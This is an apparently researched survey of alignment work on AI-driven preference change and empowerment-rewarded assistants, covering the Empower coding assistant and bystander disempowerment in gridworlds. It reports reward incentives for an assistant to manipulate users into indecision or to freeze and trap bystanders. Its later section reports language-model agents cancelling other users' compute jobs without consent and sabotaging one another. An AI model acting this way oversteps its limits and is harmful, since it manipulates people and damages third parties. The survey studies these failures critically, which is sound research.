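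A related debate is about nudges, such as placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off by their own judgment afterwards. Converting Bob would pass this test. Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge may have produced the favourable judgment, and suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this stricter test to long sequences of actions and to every θ the person might reach. This protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

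### Judging how the change happens

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly shifted from choosing θ to studying the process that changes it. *Constructive Alignment* has the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that respect limits on how it may change the person's preferences. Those preferences should remain coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation, and compatible with the person's empowerment.

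Kanwal and Tran express the limit on coherence as a formula. They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. *D*ₜ measures how much the layers conflict at step *t*, as when someone takes on more work to support a family and then has no time for it. A policy is admissible only if

Σ γᵗ *D*ₜ ≤ ε

where γ can make distant conflict count for less and ε is the amount of conflict the designer will tolerate. For endorsement, they measure how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events when looking back from the final cognitive state.

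Neither of these limits would protect Bob. A committed conspiracy theorist may have wants, goals and values that fit together very well, and he approves of his conversion in hindsight, as he does under final reward. Protecting him would depend on the requirements on beliefs and manipulation. Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch for others to develop, and designers would still have to decide how to measure each quantity and how much of it to allow.

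Other researchers judge a change in preferences by its cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Later answers deserve more weight if people changed their minds because they had thought through all the information, but training should treat mere fluctuation as noise.

Sharma and colleagues needed a workable version of this distinction to study conversations with Claude. They did not count a value judgment as distorted if the AI helped someone articulate values they already held, if it corrected a factual mistake and the person's values adjusted naturally, or if the user considered the AI's view and reached their own conclusions. Applying these criteria requires a record of the conversation, which a DR-MDP's reward functions do not use.

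*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) starts from the DR-MDP and moves from one user to a population. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, social network structure and differences between people.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) would judge a system partly by whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and can refuse, leave or revise their goals. It warns that an AI could faithfully pursue someone's stated objective while reducing their ability to change it. By this standard, an assistant would fail if it converted Bob again whenever he recovered his original outlook, even though it would be serving the values he held when he got the assistant.

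## Assistants rewarded for increasing a person's control

Designers who cannot decide which of a person's preferences an assistant should follow could instead reward it for giving the person more control over what happens, however the person uses that control. This requires a measure of control that does not depend on the person's goals. Most researchers in this area use empowerment, a measure from information theory, the mathematics of communication.

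### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure for animals and artificial agents in *Empowerment* (2005). They noticed that many things creatures seek give them more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and move to more places, and money gives a person more opportunities. Strategy in the board game Othello improved once players paid attention to how many moves they had available.

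Counting the available actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the message sent, and what its sensors pick up afterwards is the message received. The mutual information between a sent message *X* and a received message *Y* is the average number of bits that *Y* carries about *X*:

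*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) log₂ [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*)]

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each sequence, and *S* is what the agent senses *n* steps later. Many later researchers use the state of the world for *S* instead. Empowerment is 0 if nothing the agent does affects *S*. If eight action sequences reliably led to eight different states, it would be log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The *p*(*a*) that gives the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment. It differs from the way an empowerment-driven agent acts, as Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013).

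In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues replaced the best possible behaviour with the person's real behaviour. They call the result effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = E[Σ γᵗ *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ)]

E is the average over many runs, and *a*ₜ and *s*ₜ are the person's action and the state at step *t*. The later state *s*⁺ is a random number of steps ahead, about ten on average when the discount factor γ is 0.9. This version is easier to estimate because it requires only a record of what people do, not a model of everything they could do.

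### When a person has already decided

Suppose a person stands in a hallway with two doors that lead to different rooms. The later state is the room they end up in.

| Doors | How often the person chooses left | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both locked | Any | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Both unlocked | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both unlocked | 95% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Both unlocked | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

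When the doors are unlocked, the choice determines the outcome, so effective empowerment equals the uncertainty of the choice. In the third row, this is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29.

Unlocking the doors for someone who nearly always wants the left room therefore earns a helper 0.29 bits. If the helper can also make this person so undecided that they pick each door half the time, it earns another 0.71 bits. The person then enters the room they used to prefer on only half of their visits. A helper rewarded for effective empowerment thus has an incentive to steer a decided person into indecision, if it can affect what they choose. Myers and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, and none of the experiments described below tests for it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) come close to discussing it in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment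 and Capability-Based Human Power*. They show that once the goal is known, someone who pursues it without any randomness generates no further information of this kind, and they describe maximising the information and pursuing a goal as "opposite activities".

The size of the incentive depends on how many people the helper's estimate combines. Suppose a helper cannot tell apart 100 people, 50 of whom always go left and 50 always right. Each choice carries a full bit of information even though everyone has already decided, so the helper gains nothing by making anyone less decided. If 95 of the 100 want the left room, the combined figure drops to 0.29 bits, and the helper gains by persuading some of them to want the right room. A helper that knows its user well is in the position shown in the table.

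Empowerment in the original sense stays at 1 bit however firmly the person has decided, so it gives the helper no reason to cause doubt. But it also does not depend on what the person wants. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has one of four goals and three steps to act. If the helper makes the goals reachable, 13 different histories are possible, because the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none. That is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. The helper can instead block all four goals and let the person flip seven switches unrelated to them. With eight options at each step (seven switches or no flip), there are 512 histories, or 9 bits. A helper that maximises empowerment therefore blocks the goals and provides the switches. Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) avoids this by measuring power as the ability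 to reach a wide variety of goals.

Klyubin and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in 2005. By their measure, an animal that can make a visible flash in the dark should keep that ability whether or not it is useful. The maximum also includes control that people could never exercise. In an online essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give any internet user billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody could feasibly work out that sequence, yet it adds to the maximum. Effective empowerment counts only what people actually do, so it leaves that sequence out.

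Neither measure captures whether an action has the result the person intended. If the helper swapped the two rooms, every figure in the table would stay the same, though someone unaware of the swap would keep walking into the wrong room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite earlier work that made the same point about scrambling the keys of an assistive interface.

Both measures discourage a helper from replacing the person. A helper that carries the person to the left room whatever they do makes their actions irrelevant, and both figures fall to 0. For the same reason, the helper can gain by making outcomes depend on the person even when they would rather not be involved. Someone who presses a heating button on half of all evenings exerts one bit of control over the temperature each evening. An automatic thermostat would remove that control.

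### Early assistants based on options

Du and colleagues tested this kind of reward with real users in *AvE*. They added a term to the assistant's ordinary reward:

*R* = *R*(original) + *c* × (the person's empowerment)

The original reward covers general duties, such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets the weight of the new term. In a grid world, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and only the assistant could move them. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that tried to infer the person's goal from their movements. These are the results when the person started in the centre with a block on each side:

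| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every possible square | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

When the list of candidate goals was short and correct, the assistant that inferred the person's goal got them there faster than the empowerment assistant, which used no list. When the list was long or wrong, the goal-inferring assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue about where they wanted to go.

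Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Calculating empowerment during play would have taken too long, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with a copilot trained only on the game's reward, and 33% of the time with one whose reward included a small bonus based on this measure.

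The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the craft. Players' comments suggest that they lost some sideways control, though most could work with the copilot. With too large a bonus, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which kept the craft controllable but sometimes prevented the landing the player was attempting.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' altruistic helpers needed no simulator because they estimated the choice available to another agent, the leader, from observation. The researchers tried three measures of choice: the number of states the leader could reach within *n* steps, the uncertainty about which of those states it would be in, and the uncertainty about its next action, a measure they call immediate choice.

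In the grid world described earlier, a helper with a long enough horizon learned to hold the door open for the leader. In another grid, the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage that was already open. A helper with a short horizon stood at the entrance and blocked the leader, because the passage offered few options, while a helper with a longer horizon kept out of the way.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice as the helpers' reward in two larger games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader had little choice about what to do next when it was stuck waiting for its partner, and more when several apples were within reach. Rewarding the helper for how much choice the leader had worked about as well as giving it the leader's own reward. In the other game, helpers protected a leader from pursuers, and the choice-based reward worked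 better than the leader's reward. They suggest this was because the choice-based reward gave helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward mainly reflected whether the leader was caught.

Immediate choice is also the clearest example of the problem with the doors. It measures only how unpredictable the leader's next action is, so a leader that has fully decided scores 0. The leaders in these experiments had fixed policies, so a helper could change their circumstances but not how they chose. With a person who listens to advice, a helper could change both.

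### Estimating effective empowerment

AvE's random simulations scale poorly to complicated settings. Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks to estimate how much a person's action says about the future. The networks convert three things into lists of numbers:

- φ represents the current state, the person's action and the assistant's action;
- φ′ represents the current state and the assistant's action, but not the person's;
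- ψ represents a later state.

Training uses recorded interactions. The networks see real pairs of a present and a later state mixed with mismatched pairs, and they learn to give the real pairs a higher score. The score is the inner product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers in two lists and adds the results. This is called contrastive learning. Once the networks have learned well, the difference between the two scores is, up to a constant,

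(φ − φ′) · ψ(*s*⁺) ≈ log [*P*(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*s*⁺ | *s*)]

where *a* is the person's action. This difference is the assistant's reward. In the hallway, someone who goes left 95% of the time earns it log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, by going left as usual. If they go right, it earns log₂(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits. The weighted average is the 0.29 in the table. An assistant trained this way gets most of its reward when people do something unexpected that shows in the outcome.

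Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects this reward to what people want. It makes two assumptions. The first, skill coverage, is that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible ways of valuing the states of the world, so no state is more likely than another to matter to them. The second, ergodicity, is that some combination of human and assistant behaviour has a chance of reaching every state. The person must also be noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often, to a degree given by the number β. For a sufficiently long horizon, the theorem states that

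√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (average reward)

where e is about 2.718 and the average reward lies between 0 and 1. If β is 5 and effective empowerment is 0.04, the person's average reward is at least 0.11. Raising effective empowerment to 0.16 doubles the minimum to 0.22.

The theorem guarantees a minimum but does not show that maximising effective empowerment maximises the person's reward. It also averages over all possible goals, so a person with a particular goal may do worse. Real goals are unlikely to be evenly spread, and according to the paper, other distributions would generally need a correction term.

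The proof depends on the person's goal. Over a very long horizon, a single action has almost no effect on which state the person ends up in, but it still carries information about that state because it reveals something about their goal, which influences where they spend their time. The proof assumes that the goal is fixed, so the theorem does not cover an assistant that can change what someone wants.

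Myers and colleagues first tested their method in the grid world from *AvE*. With two blocks, it learned more slowly than AvE but eventually matched it. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. They then tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The simulated cook had learned by imitation, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen.

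| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Infers the cook's reward | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. AvE scored below the random assistant in each, and far below it in the cramped room, where an assistant can easily get in the way. The comparison with the random assistant shows that the new method helped, since beating AvE alone could have meant only that it did less damage.

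In one example, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, although a second pot was nearly full. This followed the cook's lead but could delay the dish in the second pot, which needed only a little more work.

No people took part in these experiments. The method requires the assistant to see the person's actions, and Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might exploit the reward.

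### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write too much by guessing what the programmer intends, and the programmer then has to find and fix the wrong guesses. The new assistant, Empower, is meant to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

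To find those points, the researchers take a finished program, cut it at a random place, and ask a language model how likely the rest is. Computer text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation for which

−log₂ *P*(continuation | the code so far) < η

where η (eta) is a threshold that the researchers choose. This means that the continuation's probability must stay above 2^(−η). In an invented example, the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The first four have a combined probability of 0.83, and adding the fifth reduces it to 0.33. With η at 0.32, the cut-off is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. The model that estimates the probabilities sees only the code, not the problem that the code should solve.

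Predictability is linked to effective empowerment because a predictable action cannot carry much information about the future. If the next token is nearly certain, the programmer exerts little control by typing it, so the assistant might as well type it. But an unpredictable token may also be unimportant. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to how the program works, but Empower may still stop there.

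The training gives the assistant no incentive to change its user. The assistant learns to copy existing text, and it receives no reward for making someone accept a suggestion or behave differently afterwards. The method is meant for human-written text, though language models wrote the programs in these experiments. A company that kept retraining the assistant on code written with its help would weaken this protection, because earlier suggestions would shape what later versions treated as predictable.

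In a double-blind study, 18 people used Empower and a second assistant, which was the same language model without the Empower training, limited to 20 tokens at a time. Each person spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant. The researchers set η to 4 for this study, which lowers the cut-off to about 6%.

| Result | Empower | Untrained assistant |
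|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher than the untrained assistant's, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. Because it made fewer, participants accepted about 17 each from Empower, compared with about 21 from the untrained assistant. They also had roughly 9,000 characters to read instead of 27,000. The study is fairly good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It is weaker evidence that empowerment is the reason, because another rule that produced short, cautious suggestions might have pleased them as much. The paper does not report whether participants solved more problems with Empower.

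Success rates are available only for simulated programmers. Two larger language models played the programmer on 554 competition problems and could accept or reject each suggestion before adding their own code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with Empower, followed by the best result from any other version of the same assistant.

| Assistant model | Gemma 3 27B as programmer | Llama 3.3 70B as programmer |
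|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 vs 7.0 | 28.2 vs 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8 vs 10.1 | 21.8 vs 19.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0 vs 10.1 | 24.9 vs 17.4 |

Empower was ahead of the other assistants in all six comparisons, though the difference between 21.8 and 19.8 is small enough to be chance. For these runs η was 0.32, so the simulated programmers worked with a much more cautious assistant than the human participants did. The comparison doesn't include a programmer working alone, so it doesn't show how much any of the assistants helped.

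The paper's original abstract reported an average improvement of 192% over a baseline trained on fixed-length continuations. The largest gain in the full results is about that size, with 28.2% of problems solved compared with 9.7%, and most of the other gains are much smaller. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, omits the 192% figure but keeps the results on preference and acceptance.

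### Do people want options?

Cannell argues that empowerment could solve most of the problem of aligning advanced AI with human values. An agent with almost any long-term goal benefits from knowledge, wealth, health and influence. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is usually a reason to worry that AI systems will seek power for themselves. Cannell applies the idea to humans and argues that if nearly every human goal also benefits from empowerment, an AI can empower people without a detailed model of their values.

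Cannell's argument assumes that instrumental convergence holds in realistic environments, that some approximation of empowerment is useful for building highly capable AI, and that such an AI learns models of itself and of others. If all three are true, Cannell concludes, the difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one is whose empowerment it maximises. Cannell adds that the human values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change over time, so building them into an AI permanently could be disastrous. An AI that maximised a person's options would also not have to choose between the original and converted versions of Bob in the conspiracy example.

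The first premise has some mathematical support. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a result by Turner and others that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open. But "most" is counted over all possible reward functions, including arbitrary ones, and people's actual goals are a tiny and unusual subset of these. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that the result guarantees nothing for any particular agent.

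One objection is that people want things other than control. They give money away, make promises they intend to keep, and spend years caring for relatives. Myers and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, using the example of a family deciding to have a child. A child leaves the family with far fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to obstruct the decision for that reason. Effective empowerment solves part of the problem because it doesn't count holidays the family would never take. But if a couple are certain they want a child, their choice generates no information, so the assistant earns no reward for protecting it and might earn some by making them hesitate.

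Cannell qualifies the claim with "almost" in the title, and concedes in the essay that creatures who valued only empowerment would never mate. The essay treats love and altruism as ways of aligning individuals with their families and allies, who together form a larger agent that also benefits from empowerment. On that view, a child might increase the family's control while reducing the parents'. The formula doesn't determine whether the assistant works for the parents or for the family, so someone would have to decide.

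Another reply is that a longer horizon corrects short-sighted mistakes. Cannell points to the helper that blocked the narrow passage when it planned only a few steps ahead and moved aside when it planned further. This works if the person loses options only temporarily. The leader could collect the apple and walk out of the passage, but someone who gives away their savings may have fewer options for the rest of their life. An assistant that looked further ahead would have a stronger reason to object to the gift.

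Cannell also argues that nearly any technical objection to an AI that empowers people applies equally to one that empowers itself. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether anyone could compute empowerment well enough, but it doesn't answer the objection about the child, which is that the assistant might increase people's options and still act against their wishes. Cannell's "golden rule" has the same problem. Under this rule, the AI would do what a person would want if that person were selfish or sufficiently focused on the long term, but many people are neither.

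Du and colleagues propose a more modest use of empowerment that avoids some of this disagreement. They would combine it with goal inference, so that an assistant would pursue a goal it understood well and otherwise protect the person's options. In the grid world, such an assistant would have cleared the blocks that the goal-inferring assistants left on top of the goal. It would also have less reason to obstruct parents who had made their wishes clear, though it would still need to recognise when they had.

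Myers and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that reduces a chosen person's control, such as a political opponent's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can also reduce bystanders' control without this reversal.

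## People nearby who are not being helped

Suppose a manager's AI assistant books meeting rooms. To keep the manager's calendar flexible, the assistant repeatedly reserves the few good rooms at the most popular times, so the rest of the team struggles to find anywhere to meet. The assistant's reward depends only on the manager's options, so leaving colleagues with fewer doesn't lower it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak, Claire Jie Zhang and Max Kleiman-Weiner, uses a similar example to introduce the problem of bystanders, people whom the helper affects but whose success is not part of its reward.

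### Bystander disempowerment

Yang and colleagues measure the harm using effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about later states. For an assistant with policy π, let *J*_B(π) be the bystander's expected effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting for less. Bystander disempowerment is the drop in this total compared with a reference assistant working in the same place with the same people:

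*D*_B = *J*_B(π_ref) − *J*_B(π)

The assistant disempowers the bystander if *D*_B is above 0. The reference can be an assistant that picks its actions at random.

In an invented example, a bystander walks down a corridor with two exits and takes each half the time, which gives them 1 bit of control per trip. The user's assistant always leaves a crate in front of one exit, so the bystander has no choice, which is 0 bits of control. A random assistant would block an exit on one trip in ten, leaving the bystander 0.9 bits on average. *D*_B is therefore 0.9 bits per trip.

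Some older measures of side effects check only whether a state can still be reached. If the assistant took over the exits and opened each at random, the bystander would still sometimes leave by either one. Such a measure could register no change, even though the bystander no longer chooses which exit to use.

### When a bystander loses control overall

An assistant may help a bystander at some moments and hinder them at others. Yang and colleagues give a condition under which the losses win. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's present and future empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both numbers are above 0. Two more quantities are needed:

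- η (eta) is how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference does, added up over the states it visits, with later visits counting for less;
- ε_out is the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does.

The theorem states that

if η × δ_B > ε_out, then *D*_B > 0.

For instance, if the assistant makes three extra trade-offs that each take 0.5 bits from the bystander, the loss is 1.5 bits. If its other actions give back at most 1 bit, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off.

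The inequality is mostly an accounting of losses. It leaves out the user's gain, δ_U, although that gain explains why training would favour these actions. Each action's loss is defined to include later effects, so one lasting loss can appear at several steps, and the sum is correct only if that loss is counted once. It is more useful to ask where trade-offs are likely to arise. Yang and colleagues point to bottlenecks that the assistant controls, such as a narrow hallway it can open for one person and close to another.

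### The gridworld experiments

To find out how often this happens, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and score 1 point on reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. Neither person's score depends on the other's. The assistant can have four levels of capability:

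| Capability | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|
| Push | Walk around and push boxes next to it |
| Push and pull | Also pull them back |
| Move any box | Move any box to a neighbouring free square, without having a body in the grid |
| Move any box and freeze | Also stop the bystander from moving for a few steps |

The main experiment used 400 randomly generated layouts and two rewards, the user's empowerment and what the paper calls "goal inference". The researchers tell the goal-inference assistant the user's goal, so it doesn't have to infer it.

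The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its capability and reward. Both extremes came from the assistant that could freeze the bystander, with the highest rate under goal inference and the lowest under empowerment. A more capable assistant is therefore not always worse for bystanders, and the choice of reward can matter more than the layout.

Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each reward treats the bystander's movement. Under goal inference, that movement is noise that can get in the user's way, so the assistant gains by stopping it. The empowerment reward already accounts for the movement, because the software estimates empowerment by simulating short continuations in which everyone, including the bystander, moves at random. The assistant therefore has less to gain from holding the bystander still.

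Because this estimate ignores how people really choose, it also removes the incentive to make a decided user hesitate.

The researchers observed four ways in which assistants disempowered bystanders:

- **Standing on the goal.** An assistant with a body can occupy the square that the bystander is trying to reach.
- **Building a bottleneck.** In one layout, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway to let the user out, which shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it never pulled the box back.
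- **Leaving the bystander trapped.** The assistant frees the user and does nothing for the bystander. If the bystander was shut in from the start, this counts as disempowerment only because the reference assistant would sometimes have let them out.
- **Freezing.** The assistant stops the bystander from moving at all.

### What changed between versions

The paper's conclusions have changed since it first appeared as *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), a one-page abstract by three of the four researchers. The abstract was about caregiving, where an assistant may share a home with relatives and other carers. It announced extensions of empowerment that would help one person without harming another.

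The first full version, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, followed in November 2025. It had no theorem and used hand-designed layouts because the effect does not occur everywhere. It tested four rewards, none of which used the user's goal, and all four disempowered the bystander in every example layout. An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but it harmed the bystander about as much. Limiting what an assistant can do may therefore make it less useful without protecting anyone else.

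The researchers then made 110 variations of one layout by moving the goals and another object. The empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from blocking the way with a box. The effect persisted when the user and the bystander wanted different things, so competition for the same goal was not the cause.

The 2025 version presented its results as a challenge to the idea that rewards which ignore people's goals are inherently safer than rewards which use them. The revised results still challenge that idea, since 27% is far from safe. But the revised version also found that the assistant that knew the user's goal could do far more damage, and its new title no longer singles out empowerment.

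### Rewarding the assistant for both people

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues call joint empowerment. They tried this in the 106 layouts where the original reward had caused harm, and it prevented most of that harm. According to the main text, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. An appendix lists 51 layouts with a rise, which is 48%, so the paper may have swapped the two percentages.

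The improvements were small. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it was 2.08% above its level with a random assistant. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander reached more goals than under the original reward, but the user reached significantly fewer. In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss is a failure of the remedy or a fair consequence of sharing a hallway is a matter of judgement.

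Yang and colleagues credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, Salge and colleagues, 2020), but the two definitions differ. The earlier one treats the group as a single organism and measures how much information everyone's combined actions carry about the next state. For example, a landing light might have a switch at each end of the stairs, either of which changes the light. If two people each decide at random whether to flip their switch, the pair has 1 bit of control over the light. Neither person's action alone predicts whether the light ends up on, so their individual empowerments sum to 0.

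Neither version accounts for how control is divided. An assistant rewarded for the sum would still take 1.5 bits of control from a bystander to give the user 2. Weighting the bystander's control by more than 4/3 would prevent that trade, but someone has to choose the weight.

### Whom to count, and how much

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had already studied such weights, which they call caring coefficients. They add other agents' expected rewards to the acting agent's own, each multiplied by a coefficient. In one experiment, two agents each need the only key to a factory. The second agent follows a fixed script, and the first learns what to do with the key:

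| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gives almost no weight to the second agent's reward, it leaves with the key. Returning the key lowers the first agent's own reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent waits for the second to finish before it starts. A very small weight prevented nearly all the damage here, which is encouraging for cases where the assistant blocks someone through carelessness. It would help less where the user and the bystander really compete.

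Too much weight on one bystander can harm another. In a second example, a neighbour loses 20 points whenever someone crosses their garden. An agent that ignores the neighbour takes the short cut through the garden, and one that gives the neighbour a weight of 1 goes round. With a weight of 10, preventing a crossing is worth 200 points to the agent, so it gives up 50 points to put up a fence. The fence forces a third agent to take the long way, even though the first agent values the third as much as itself.

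The agent's behaviour also depends on how it weighs the effects on different people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have an agent choose where to leave a doll that several others want to play with. If it maximises their average expected reward, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it considers only whoever would be worst off, it minimises the doll's distance from the farthest one. If it is penalised for making anyone worse off than at the start but gets no credit for making them better off, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one of the others.

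This last rule suits bystanders fairly well, since an AI may have to avoid interfering with them without having to help them. The rule still requires listing the people who count and estimating what each one wants or can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant could know every bystander's possible actions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* instead builds fairness across a population into its measure of power.

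### Choosing the reference

A bystander's measured loss also depends on what the trained assistant is compared with. In the corridor example, suppose a random assistant would block an exit on six trips out of ten, leaving the bystander with 0.4 bits per trip. A trained assistant that blocks an exit on five trips out of ten leaves 0.5 bits. *D*_B is −0.1, so by this definition the trained assistant does not disempower the bystander, even though the bystander would have 1 bit with no assistant.

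Other references cause trouble when designers turn them into penalties, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed with small examples:

| Compared with | Bad incentive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Prevents changes that others make | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer cannot eat it |
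| A world in which the agent never acted | Undoes its own good work | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts it back |

The rule that left the doll in place uses the starting state as its baseline, so it could also lead an assistant to prevent changes that others make. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and simulating what follows in each case. To do this, a household assistant would need a good model of what everyone nearby is about to do.

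### From small grids to shared workplaces

The percentages from Disempower-Grid do not estimate how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The generated layouts are 5-by-5 grids in which the user starts boxed in, so there is a lot to gain from moving boxes and little room to put them. The user and the bystander are simulated and follow fixed policies. A real bystander might complain, push the box back or find another route, and the researchers leave such responses to future work.

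Language models in more realistic settings provide some evidence, though these agents were instructed to serve their users, not rewarded for their users' success. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each simulated user a separate agent and had the agents share something scarce. In one setting, the users were researchers whose agents drew on the same computing budget. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, according to a model that judged consent. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so a reward for the group's total output could encourage the interference.

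In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that violated the request. A single agent serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as the teams. Conflicts can also escalate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents with incompatible instructions sabotaging one another's work and locking each other out of a shared machine.

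Some of the harm in the group bookings came from poor timing. Another agent almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but it arrived before the order was placed in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73.1% of them, compared with 45.5% when they reran the cases without the check. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%.

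## An objective built on how many goals people can reach

An assistant rewarded only for its user's control has no reason to protect anyone else's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a theory paper published in August 2026 by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, proposes an objective that counts the power of everyone the assistant affects and gives most weight to those with the least. The paper defines power as the ability to reach a wide range of goals, and the assistant never tries to find out which goals a person actually has. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version with more worked examples.

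### One person's power

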